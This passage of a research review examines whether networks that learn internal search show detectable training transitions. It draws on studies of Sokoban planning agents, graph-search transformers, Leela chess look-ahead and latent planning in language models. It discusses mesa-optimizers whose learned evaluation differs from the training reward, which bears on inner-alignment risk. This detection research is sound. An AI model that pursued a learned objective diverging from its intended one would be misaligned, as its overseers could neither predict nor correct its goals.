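Agreement across seeds helps to rule out noise. If breaks fell at random times, there would be less than a 1% chance that the breaks in three seeds all fell within some window covering 5% of training. But a smooth curve, or one that responds to the end of the learning-rate warm-up, can also bend at the same step in every seed. Disagreement doesn't prove that a transition is spurious, either. In modular addition, all five seeds finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at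 different times.

The Bau Lab notes also recommend looking for several related measurements that change together. A joint change is most convincing when the measurements are independent, such as an attention pattern and performance on held-out questions. Fourteen statistics of the same weights are not independent, so together they add little evidence beyond what one of them provides.

### Unexpected structures and the LLC

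For an argument that no search formed, the most important difference between the methods is whether they could have revealed a mechanism nobody had thought of.

| Method | Could it flag an unexpected structure? | What it would most likely miss |
|---|---|---|
| Progress measures | No | The same ability implemented differently |
| Behavioural tests with training interventions | Only indirectly, as with BERT's other strategy | Mechanisms that the tests never exercise |
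| Circuit tracking | No | Circuits for tasks outside the test set |
| Crosscoders | Yes, as a new feature | Operations on features, and anything lost in reconstruction |
| Hidden Markov models | Yes, as an unexplained new state | Mechanisms that barely affect the weight statistics |
| LLC | Yes, as a change in complexity | Simultaneous changes that cancel out |

Hoogland and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison with the LLC. Their separate analysis of their language model's outputs matched only two of the four LLC boundaries. Neither method relied on knowing about induction heads. The mismatch could mean that the LLC is more sensitive or that the other two boundaries matter less.

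Angelica Chen and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension in BERT, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a model's representations vary. It fell steeply just before the attention structure appeared, rose until grammatical accuracy began to improve, and then declined again. The LLC of the small language model also fell while previous-token heads formed, but this is a looser comparison because the measures and models are different.

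A better comparison would use a network in which researchers already know when the mechanism formed. In modular addition, the local learning coefficient should change soon after epoch 1,400 if it responds to the mechanism, and mainly after epoch 9,400 if it responds to the removal of memorized answers. The same comparison for search requires a network with a known search mechanism and a way to measure it at each checkpoint, such as the probes for plans that researchers have trained on Sokoban agents.

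## Testing checkpoints for search: the Sokoban agents

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Playing well therefore requires accounting for consequences many moves ahead, so researchers often use the game to study planning. It is also the best available test case for premise 2, because some networks trained on it have learned to search, and researchers have examined checkpoints from their training as well as the finished networks.

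### An agent with no built-in planner

Game programs that plan usually have a model of the game, which predicts the result of each move, and a search procedure that uses the model. A model-free agent has no such model and learns only from rewards. In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) built a model-free agent from general-purpose parts and relied on training to produce planning.

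The agents use a design called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which has a memory laid out like the board. It updates the memory for each square mainly from the neighbouring squares, using the same weights everywhere. The most studied version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move, with each run called a "tick".

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained such an agent for 250 million transitions (single moves) on levels with an 8-by-8 grid, four boxes and four targets. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing a level, and lost 0.01 per step. After training, it solved 97.3% of unseen levels, though this alone doesn't show that it searches.

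Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms plans, or sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. Planning in this sense is internal search over courses of action, and showing that an agent does it requires evidence for each part of the definition.

### Finding the plans

To find plans, Bush and colleagues used probes, small classifiers that read a chosen concept from a network's activations. For each square, one concept was the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the other was the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct label depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers let the agent play each level to the end and then labelled the earlier positions.

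Each probe took as input only the 32 numbers that one layer of the agent stores for one square. With 160 weights, it was too small to compute a route by itself. The table shows the probes' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. Each score is an average over the five possible answers, so that the very common answer "never" doesn't dominate.

| What the probe predicts | From the agent's third layer | From the raw contents of the square |
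|---|---|---|
| The agent's next approach | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| The next box push | 0.87 | 0.25 |

The agent's memory therefore contains information about its future route that isn't visible on the square itself.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores an ordered list of its next ten actions. Probes for this list read a whole layer and had 10,240 weights, but did only slightly better than probes that read the raw board. A researcher who had tested only for this list would have found little sign of the agent's plan.

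### Evidence that the agent evaluates plans

Decoding the plan after every tick shows how it changes. In one level, the plan first routed a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box, but a few ticks later it used a longer route. In other levels, the plan first had two boxes going to the same target, then redirected one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route during play, the plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in only some levels. These are selected examples from hand-designed levels, so they don't show how often the agent evaluates its plans.

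In a more systematic test of extra compute, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, giving it 15 extra ticks of computation. The decoded plans became more accurate over those ticks, as expected if the agent was still working them out.

In another set of levels, the obvious first push blocked a corridor that had another box at its far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra computation steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 squares long and three when it was 14. Bush and colleagues take this as evidence of search, but the agent passes information mostly between neighbouring squares, so any computation that spreads across the board by this route would take longer in a longer corridor. The extra-compute test is therefore better evidence that the agent computes step by step than that it compares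 alternatives.

The best evidence of comparison comes from the weights of another DRC agent. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained that agent and found that its internal plan predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. In their later study, Taufeeque and colleagues found the plan in individual channels, where a channel is one of the 32 numbers stored for every square, taken across the whole board. A high value in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. They labelled 59 of the agent's 96 channels as carrying plans and described three mechanisms that act on them:

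- **Plan-extension kernels** are small grids of weights that lengthen a route by one square at a time. Some work forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets, so the two partial routes can meet.
- **Pruning** begins at obstacles, which produce negative values. The extension kernels carry these values back along the route, which weakens it and lets another route take over.
- **Winner-takes-all weights** make channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so that only the strongest stays active.

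Taufeeque and colleagues intervened on the network to test two of these mechanisms. In a level with two equally good routes, both routes appeared in the channels at the first tick, and the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. To test pruning, they collected cases, from 512 levels, in which part of a plan collapsed next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the collapse in 85% of cases in the channels for distant moves and 49% in the short-term channels, which cover the next few moves. They attribute the lower figure to negative values having other uses in the short-term channels.

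These experiments show that the agent forms competing candidate routes and rejects some of them because of obstacles. The agent lost 0.1 points per step in training, so it should prefer short routes, and it usually chooses them. But when Taufeeque and colleagues started it with two unfinished routes in memory, each two squares from completion, it chose the one of length 13 over the one of length 7. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one still needed two, it chose the shorter one. The agent seems to favour whichever route connects first and most strongly, which in ordinary play is usually the shorter one.

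Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, with a learned evaluation that differs from its training reward. The agent also has goal-directed machinery, because its evaluation favours an outcome in its environment, getting boxes to targets. But their account is incomplete. For example, they can't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another.

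### Editing the plans

A network could represent a plan without using it, so Bush and colleagues edited the plans and watched what the agent did. A probe has a vector $w_k$ for each answer $k$. Adding this vector to the agent's memory $g$ for a square,

$$g' = g + w_k$$

makes the memory look more as if $k$ were the answer there.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without an edit, the agent took the short option. The researchers added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they added random vectors of similar magnitude.

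| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls are weaker evidence than their average success rates suggest. For the agent's path at layer 3, success rates across the five sets of random vectors had a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so at least one set must have worked often. This may be because almost any disturbance can put the agent off the short path, leaving only the long one. For the box's route at layer 3, the control's success rate was consistently low, averaging 4.1% with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so the intervention's 80.6% success rate there is the most convincing result.

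On another 200 levels, the agent failed every time without extra thinking steps but solved most with them. Adding suitable probe vectors let it solve such levels without the extra steps. Supplying part of a plan can therefore replace the time needed to find it, which links the decoded plans to the benefit from extra computation.

A failed edit doesn't prove that a plan is absent. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes also pick up channels that are merely correlated with the plan. When they tried to change the agent's next move, editing the agent-movement channels directly worked 53% of the time, while editing with a probe's vectors worked 21% of the time. For box movements, the success rates were 86% and 83%.

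### How planning developed during training

Bush and colleagues repeated part of this analysis during training. They saved a checkpoint every million transitions for the first 50 million of the 250 million, and measured three things at each:

- how accurately probes could read the two concepts
- how much the decoded plan improved between the first and fifteenth extra tick
- how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent solved after five steps of standing still

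The researchers had to train new probes for every checkpoint because the correct labels depend on the agent's behaviour, which changes during training, and because a probe trained on an earlier checkpoint might miss a plan that the network now stores differently.

All three measures rose in the same early period. Checkpoints benefited more from extra thinking time if they had more accurate plan representations or could improve their plans during that time. Bush and colleagues say the representations "largely emerge early on in training" and continue to improve slightly after 50 million transitions. This describes a steep but gradual rise rather than a jump. Their plots of one measure against another have no time axis, so they show that the measures rose together but not how quickly.

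The correlation is weaker evidence than the edits. Many abilities improve early in training, and any two that do will be correlated across checkpoints. The probe scores could also rise partly because the agent's behaviour becomes more regular and so easier to predict. Retraining the raw-board probes at each checkpoint too would show how much of the rise this explains. Making the edits at each checkpoint would be a stronger test, but Bush and colleagues edited only finished agents.

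In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues measured the benefit of eight extra thinking steps over a much longer training run of 2 billion steps. The benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps, or 3.5% of training. It then grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, presumably because the agent was learning to solve more of those without the extra thinking steps. They also found that the agent sometimes moves in circles at the start of a level, which gives it extra computation, and that training rewards this. An agent that already gives itself time to think may gain less from added thinking steps. A decline in the benefit therefore doesn't show that search is disappearing, and the test should include levels hard enough that the agent still fails many of them.

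The two runs also show that premise 1 is ambiguous. It defines a transition as fast compared with the whole of training, so the same development could count as a transition or not depending on when the developers stopped training. A rise lasting 50 million steps would take up 20% of the run by Bush and colleagues but only 2.5% of the longer one.

### The apparent jump at 10 to 19 million steps

The later study by Taufeeque and colleagues seems to give stronger support to premise 1. They tracked the winner-takes-all weights and called the change in the window from 10 to 19 million steps a "rapid phase transition". Let $s$ be the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves, and $c$ the average weight between channels for different directions. Their score is

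$$\frac{s - c}{|s| + |c|}$$

In a winner-takes-all mechanism, each direction reinforces itself and suppresses the others, so $s$ is positive and $c$ is negative. The fraction's numerator and denominator are then equal, so weights of 0.001 and −0.001 score +1, the same as the final values of about 0.5 and −0.2. If both signs are reversed, the score is −1. The score falls between −1 and +1 only when $s$ and $c$ have the same sign.

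The score would therefore appear to change sharply even if the weights changed at a steady rate. Suppose $s$ rises linearly to 0.5, crossing zero at 14 million steps, and $c$ falls linearly to −0.2, crossing zero at 15 million.

| Step (millions) | $s$ | $c$ | Score | $s - c$ as a share of its final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0035 | 0.0015 | −1 | −0.7% |
| 10 | −0.0010 | 0.0005 | −1 | −0.2% |
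| 19 | 0.0013 | −0.0004 | +1 | 0.2% |
| 200 | 0.047 | −0.019 | +1 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.248 | −0.099 | +1 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 0.500 | −0.200 | +1 | 100% |

In this invented run, the score rises from −1 to +1 within a million steps, or 0.05% of training. The score is at its maximum at 19 million steps, even though the weights are still almost as far from their final values as they were at the start.

The real weights probably didn't grow linearly, and may have grown much faster early on, but the score can't show this. Taufeeque and colleagues report that both weights were near zero for the first 10 million steps and still growing after 19 million. Plotting $s - c$ and marking the steps at which it reached 10% and 90% of its final value would show how long the change took.

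Measuring when the mechanism began to work would be better still. Researchers could give each checkpoint levels with two equally good routes and count how often one route suppresses the other, with and without the winner-takes-all connections. Weights of 0.001 are unlikely to suppress anything, so the mechanism may have started working long after its weights had the right signs.

Another reason for caution is that the evidence for an abrupt change comes from the signs of two averages in a single run. Most of the four additional seeds also developed the winner-takes-all pattern, but the researchers examined those networks only after training, so those results don't show whether the timing replicates. The study tracked only the winner-takes-all weights, so it doesn't show when plan extension or pruning formed. It also used channel labels from the finished network, and a channel that ends up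 representing "box right" may have done something else at 5 million steps.

### A procedure for testing any checkpoint

The two research groups' methods combine into a test for search that researchers could apply to each checkpoint:

1. Choose problems on which looking ahead gives better results than habit, including some that the finished network can't solve without extra computation.
2. Write down what a plan would consist of, in terms that can be checked against what the network later does, and where in the network it might be stored.
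3. Run the checkpoint on these problems and train new probes on its activations. Train the same kind of probe on the raw input for comparison.
4. Give the network extra computation. Measure whether the decoded plans become more accurate and whether the network solves more problems.
5. Change a problem so that the current plan no longer works, and see whether the network replaces the plan. Then block the signal that seems to reject bad plans and check whether they survive.
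6. Edit the plan, and count only the behaviour that the edit should produce. Repeat with several sets of random vectors and report how much their results vary.

The third step tests whether plans exist, the fourth and fifth test whether the network evaluates them, and the sixth tests whether they affect its actions.

These tests require a lot of prior knowledge. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the agent would store its plan square by square and in a form that a linear probe could read. Both assumptions suited a network whose memory has the same layout as the board. The labels came from the agent's later moves. For a network that only answers questions, and so makes no moves, researchers would have to guess what candidates it might search over, perhaps possible explanations, and find another way to label them.

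The extra-compute test also needs a way to give the network more computation. A recurrent agent can simply wait, but many networks perform a fixed number of operations per answer. Bush and colleagues also examined a Sokoban agent of this kind, with 24 blocks of layers and no memory. They followed its plan from layer to layer instead. Probes for box movements became more accurate until about layer 10, and those for the agent's own movements until about layer 16. (Researchers have used similar layer-by-layer methods on chess networks.)

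The test can also miss search. In a smaller DRC agent with one layer and nine ticks per move, probes found plans and the edits worked, but five extra thinking steps let the agent solve only 0.8% more medium levels. In another agent, with nine layers and one tick per move, the agent-movement plans were clear only in the last two layers, and the edits needed vectors four times as strong. A researcher who relied on extra computation alone, or probed only the early layers, could have concluded that these agents don't plan.

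## When search, look-ahead and planning appear in transformers

The Sokoban agents plan with a recurrent memory that they update many times. A transformer instead runs a fixed stack of layers for each output, so any search inside it must fit within those layers. Researchers have found search or look-ahead in transformers that work on graphs, chess positions and text. In most cases they examined only the finished network, so there is much more evidence that these mechanisms exist than there is about how they formed.

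### Searching a graph in one pass

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find paths in directed graphs. Each problem lists a graph's edges in random order and names a start and a goal vertex. The network must output the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal in a single forward pass, without generating intermediate steps.

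Whether a network learned the task depended on its training problems. In ordinary random graphs, looking one or two edges ahead is usually enough, and a network trained on them did badly on problems that required looking five ahead. Saparov and colleagues therefore generated a balanced set of problems, in which the required look-ahead varied evenly up to 20 steps and the obvious shortcuts failed. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these problems was almost perfect on every test they gave it.

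To find out how the network worked, researchers altered individual attention weights, recorded which changes affected the answer, and reconstructed the chain of operations behind it. The network uses a method they call path merging. At each vertex, it stores a set of other vertices already found to be reachable from there. In each layer, it expands this set by adding the set stored at one of its outermost vertices. If every merge is as large as possible, the reach doubles with each layer, so three merges extend it from one step to eight. Many of the network's merges were smaller than this. The analysis found path merging in the trained networks but not in an untrained one.

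Path merging fits the definition of internal search, although the network evaluates all the candidates at the same time. The candidates are the vertices next to the start, and the network chooses one from which it can reach the goal. The network has no goal of its own in the sense that matters for safety, because the "goal" is part of the question and training rewards only the right answer. This is a fairly clear case of a network that only predicts but still learned to search.

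Saparov and colleagues tracked only the loss during training. Their networks first settled at a local minimum with a loss near 1, and the successful ones later found the real solution. Larger networks reached the local minimum sooner, but a network's size had no clear relation to how much more training it needed to find the solution. The period at the local minimum resembles the plateaus of saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Saparov and colleagues looked for path merging only after training, so it is unclear when the merging operations formed. They may have built up during the plateau, as the relevant weights did in the bit-string task that Barak and colleagues studied, or they may have formed as the loss fell. Running the same analysis on checkpoints from the plateau could distinguish these possibilities.

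Search also became harder to learn as the graphs grew. With the network's size fixed, the share of 14 random seeds that learned the task within 236 million examples fell almost to zero. Adding parameters did not help. Letting the network write out its steps reduced the number of layers it needed, but it still struggled with larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently. Some seeds learned to search while others with the same setup did not, so one run's failure to learn search is weak evidence that the next run will fail.

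### Training data that favour a shortcut

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain why a network may learn a shortcut even when it could learn the correct algorithm. Their networks receive a table of the edges in an undirected graph and predict, for every pair of vertices, whether a path connects them. A two-layer transformer trained on sparse random graphs with 20 vertices was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but it almost never got every pair right on graphs made of two separate ten-vertex chains.

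Ye and colleagues analyse this with a simplified transformer in which each layer appends its output to the earlier ones instead of adding it. With $L$ layers, this network can recognize connections of up to $3^L$ steps, and they prove that it can't go further if its weights are non-negative. Two layers are therefore enough for nine steps, the length of a ten-vertex chain, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the failure.

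If the network treats all vertex labels alike, its weights split into two parts. One part carries out the algorithm, which spreads information along the edges by multiplying the table of edges by itself. The other is a heuristic that predicts a connection between any two vertices that both have many edges, regardless of the paths between them. The training data determine which part dominates. Training suppresses the heuristic if all connected pairs in the data are joined by paths short enough for the algorithm to detect. The algorithm misses pairs connected only by longer paths, so the heuristic can lower the loss on them, and training strengthens it if the data contain enough such pairs. When Ye and colleagues trained only on graphs without such pairs, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the algorithm.

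Ye and colleagues also used the split as a progress measure, to follow how the algorithm formed in a one-layer network trained on eight-vertex graphs. At first, the algorithm and the heuristic both took up a growing share of the weights, as the network learned to treat the labels alike. Then the algorithm's share kept growing while the heuristic's shrank. From the first phase alone, one could tell that the network was becoming more organized, but not which solution it would end up with.

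This algorithm is less clearly a search than path merging, because the network outputs every connection instead of choosing among candidates. The result still matters for premise 3. A shortcut and an algorithm can score equally well on data like the training data, so explaining a transition requires tests on which the two would give different answers.

### Learning depth-first search

Depth-first search follows one branch of a graph until it finds the target or reaches a dead end, then backs up and tries another branch. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that gradient-based training can teach this procedure to a two-layer transformer. The network outputs each vertex as it visits it, so the search takes place over many forward passes, each of which only chooses the next vertex.

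Two attention heads in the second layer determine that choice. The forward head gives a high score to any unvisited neighbouring vertex that the network can move to. The backtracking head gives a lower score to the vertex from which the network first arrived at the current one. The network therefore moves forward whenever it can and otherwise goes back.

The proof divides training into two stages. In a short first stage, two unhelpful settings of the heads fall to zero or below. In the second, the strength of the forward signal grows in proportion to $2 \ln t$ and that of the backtracking signal in proportion to $\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. The network's error shrinks even on graphs that it never saw in training. For graphs with $N$ vertices, the error on the worst case falls at least as fast as

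$$t^{-(N-1)/N}$$

up to a constant factor. In experiments with 16 vertices, the first stage ended at a time of about 0.3. The network handled most test situations correctly from about time 40, but did not master the last type until about time 20,000. In these hard cases, the current vertex had an edge leading back to the vertex from which the network had come, so both heads favoured going back.

After the first stage, the theory predicts steady growth with no moment at which search switches on, but a plot with a linear time axis could easily suggest a jump near the start. Ignoring constants, a signal that grows as $\ln t$ reaches half its final strength at the square root of the run's length. In a run of length 500,000, that is at about 707, or 0.14% of training. The jump looks even sharper in a longer run, since the halfway point in a run of one billion comes after only 0.003% of training.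 On a logarithmic time axis, the same signal rises in a straight line.

The proof rests on strong assumptions:

- The first layer, which copies information from the preceding token, is already in place and does not change.
- In the second layer, training adjusts only the weights that determine where the heads attend.
- The training data consist of a single graph shape under every possible relabelling of its vertices.
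- The trainable weights start from a particular small pattern. If they all start equal, the backtracking head may never become active.

So the theorem covers how a network learns its last piece when the rest is already in place. This may also be why there is no long plateau. In the earlier theory, long plateaus arose because several small factors had to grow together, but here only one set of weights starts small. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect search to form smoothly if training had to build every layer.

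The learned procedure is also not internal search in the strict sense. Within a pass, the network checks whether it has already visited a vertex but doesn't evaluate where that vertex leads. It explores in the written trace, which an observer can read. Ma and Sojoudi also construct deeper networks that look ahead within each pass. With $k$ layers, these networks can check whether a move leads to the target within $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps, which is 9 for six layers and 129 for ten. The reach roughly doubles with each layer, much as it can in path merging. But Ma and Sojoudi designed these weights by hand and did not prove that training would find them.

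### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines an explicit search program with a neural network that proposes moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search program. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate representation for each of the 64 squares and chooses a move in one forward pass.

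Jenner and colleagues tested the chess network Leela on 22,500 puzzles that it solves but a smaller version does not. Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position that changed its preferred move, then copied the activations for one square from the second run into the first. If the network's choice changed a lot, that square held information the network needed.

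The square where the player's piece would land after the opponent's reply was unexpectedly important. (Jenner and colleagues call this the third move, counting the reply as the second.) Patching this square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding this square, the altered square and the destination of the immediate move, the most important square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

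One attention head often carries information from this future square back to the square of the immediate move. The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights per position, and setting only the weight that links these two squares to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe decoded the future move with 92% accuracy.

These results are good evidence of look-ahead, since the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. Search also requires comparing alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tests whether the network does this, using 609 puzzles with more than one promising line of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of information about moves as far ahead as the seventh,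 although probes for that move were not very accurate. The mechanism varies with the type of puzzle. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, and for some other types of puzzle no single head stands out.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) identified which internal features support each candidate move. They found that the network evaluates different moves along largely parallel pathways. In one position, White could checkmate immediately, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues attribute the mistake to features that overweighted White's own defence.

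Any network that scores every legal move trivially has candidates and evaluations, but Leela's scores also depend on moves that it represents several turns ahead. Leela probably meets the definition of internal search in some positions. The evidence that it rejects bad lines is less direct than for the Sokoban agents, where researchers blocked the signal that rejects a plan and the plan survived.

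During training, Leela's network learns to predict which moves the search program will examine most. The loss is an ordinary prediction loss, but the search program is designed to win, so predicting it well requires finding winning moves. A network trained only to predict can therefore acquire look-ahead directed at winning.

### When other habits override look-ahead

A network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, Leela favoured the correct move at an intermediate layer and then abandoned it. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that passed the same filters.

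Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles and found the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. Probes decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The result of this look-ahead was overridden because the later layers increasingly favoured safe play, while 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice.

To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved, so the preference for safety does help in some positions. The training objective doesn't explain the mistakes, because the search program used in training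 made an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move when run on the forgotten puzzles. The network seems to have learned a preference that works in ordinary games and applied it in positions where it fails.

Puzzle scores could therefore be misleading about when look-ahead emerged. If look-ahead formed while a stronger mechanism still determined the output, the score would stay low. A later rise might only mean that the stronger mechanism had weakened, much as test accuracy in modular addition rose only once the memorized answers were gone.

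These four studies of Leela examined finished networks, so they do not show when look-ahead appeared. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, followed a chess network during training, but they measured how it learned to make legal moves. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to imitate the moves of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. In an example position, it first learned to move its own pieces and not the opponent's. Across their test positions, it learned to choose a legal move before it learned to assign high probability to all the legal moves. This happened mostly within the first million training steps. Legality depends mainly on the current position, so these results provide little evidence about look-ahead.

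Researchers could find out when look-ahead emerges by applying activation patching to a series of checkpoints. They should use the same puzzles at every checkpoint. If they used only the puzzles that each checkpoint solved, the set would change over training and be very small early on. Sandmann and colleagues detected look-ahead even in puzzles that the network got wrong, which suggests that a fixed set could work.

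### Planned words in language models

A language model that writes "an accountant" has to choose "an" before it writes the noun. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use cases like this to test for latent planning, meaning planning that a model does not write out. Their definition requires an internal representation that causes the model to produce a particular word or idea later, and also causes it to produce earlier words that fit. Decoding a future word with a probe is not enough, because a probe could predict the next numbers in 0, 2, 4, 6 from a model that was only continuing a pattern.

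Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, using prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The two smallest models always continued with "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the models in between improved steadily with size. The models contained features that represented the coming noun, and switching these off made a correct "an" less likely. Making these features five times as strong raised the probability of "an" in many cases where a model had failed. This also worked in the 4-billion and 8-billion models, so they had parts of the mechanism but used it unreliably.

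Longer plans were rare. When the models completed rhyming couplets, they often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen therefore found look-ahead over a short distance. The model could produce these results without comparing "accountant" with other possible nouns, so the results are not evidence of internal search.

The five models in the study are separate networks, each at the end of its own training, not five stages in the growth of one model. The emergence with scale in the study's title is therefore a comparison across model sizes. The same smooth improvement across sizes could come from very different training histories. For example, each model might learn the right article for each noun suddenly, at different times for different nouns, with larger models learning more nouns before training ended. Or every model might improve a little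 at each step.

A larger model also isn't simply equivalent to a smaller one that has trained for longer. In the Pythia runs that van der Wal and colleagues studied, for example, the first change of state came much later on average at 410 million parameters than at 160 million.

However, researchers could apply the method to checkpoints by strengthening the features for the planned noun at each one and seeing when this begins to produce the right article. If it works before the model can choose the right article unaided, the parts of the mechanism formed before the behaviour did. As with circuits, researchers would have to identify the features again at each checkpoint.

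### Optimization in the prompt

In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues proposed that transformers learn to run an optimizer on the example inputs and answers in their prompt, in effect performing gradient descent on them. Jenner and colleagues call this an interesting case of learned optimization or reasoning, but note that such work has used simple tasks and models trained specifically for research.

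The linear regression task that Zhang and colleagues studied, in which the network infers a rule $y_n = w \cdot x_n$ from examples, shows what the claim means. Suppose that a program starts with the guess $w = 0$ and takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the average squared error on the examples. Its new guess is $\eta$ times the average of $y_n x_n$, so for a new input $x_q$ it predicts

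$$\hat y_q = \eta \, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} y_n\,(x_n \cdot x_q)$$

where $N$ is now the number of pairs. A single layer of linear attention can compute exactly this. But the formula is also a sum of the known answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one. Both descriptions are correct, so finding this computation in a network doesn't settle whether it contains an optimizer. The network forms one estimate and never compares it with another.

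A deeper network could repeat the step and improve its guess from layer to layer, which would be closer to search. Its objective would still be to fit the examples in the prompt, so it would search for an accurate answer without needing any preference about the world.

The one-layer version is a useful contrast with the graph and chess networks because researchers have followed its training closely. Zhang and colleagues found that it learned regression in one abrupt drop in loss or in several, depending on how they parameterized the attention weights. Each drop marked new structure, but none of that structure compared candidates or pursued a goal. The depth-first search in Ma and Sojoudi's work, by contrast, developed through smooth logarithmic growth. Researchers therefore can't tell from the shape of the training curve whether a network has learned to search, and they have to examine its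 internal computation to identify the new structure.

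## Whether search must appear as a detectable transition

Premise 1 is that a network that learns to search always goes through a transition. The main argument for it is that search has several parts that are useless separately, and the main objection is that this is false in most real training runs.

### Why search might have to form suddenly

Search needs a generator that proposes candidates, an evaluator that scores them, and a selector that uses the scores to choose the output. Candidate moves don't help a network that can't tell good moves from bad ones, and scores are useless unless they affect the output. SGD strengthens a part only if that lowers the loss at that moment, so the gradient on each part should stay small until the network has partly built all three.

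A toy model shows how long this could take. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the strengths of the three parts, and suppose that the benefit of search is their product. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$, gradient descent in very small steps gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

and similar equations for $b$ and $c$. If the parts start equal they stay equal, so early growth follows

$$\frac{da}{dt} = a^2, \qquad a(t) = \frac{1}{100 - t} \ \text{ for } a(0) = 0.01$$

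The plateau therefore lasts about 100 units of time. The table uses the full equation, in which growth slows as the benefit approaches its maximum.

| Time | Strength of each part | Benefit, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.0008% |
| 75 | 0.04 | 0.006% |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 95 | 0.20 | 0.8% |
| 98 | 0.47 | 11% |
| 99 | 0.75 | 41% |
| 100 | 0.97 | 91% |

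The benefit takes 98 units to reach 10% and only two more to reach 90%.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a model of this kind, with three vectors in place of three numbers, to explain the sudden formation of induction heads. They then tested the explanation on a two-layer transformer. Each problem showed the network two labelled handwritten characters and then a third to label. The labels changed from problem to problem, so the network had to find the matching character and copy its label. At first it only guessed between the two labels shown, so its accuracy stayed near 50% for a while before rising suddenly to almost 100%.

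To separate the parts, the researchers trained the network again with some of its computations clamped, meaning they supplied the correct intermediate result from the start. When they supplied the matching step, the network learned copying smoothly, with no plateau. When they supplied the copying step, a short plateau and a jump remained, so matching had to contain more than one part. This left three parts: a first layer that passes on information about the previous item, a matching step and a copying step. The network learned each part more or less smoothly when the other two were in place.

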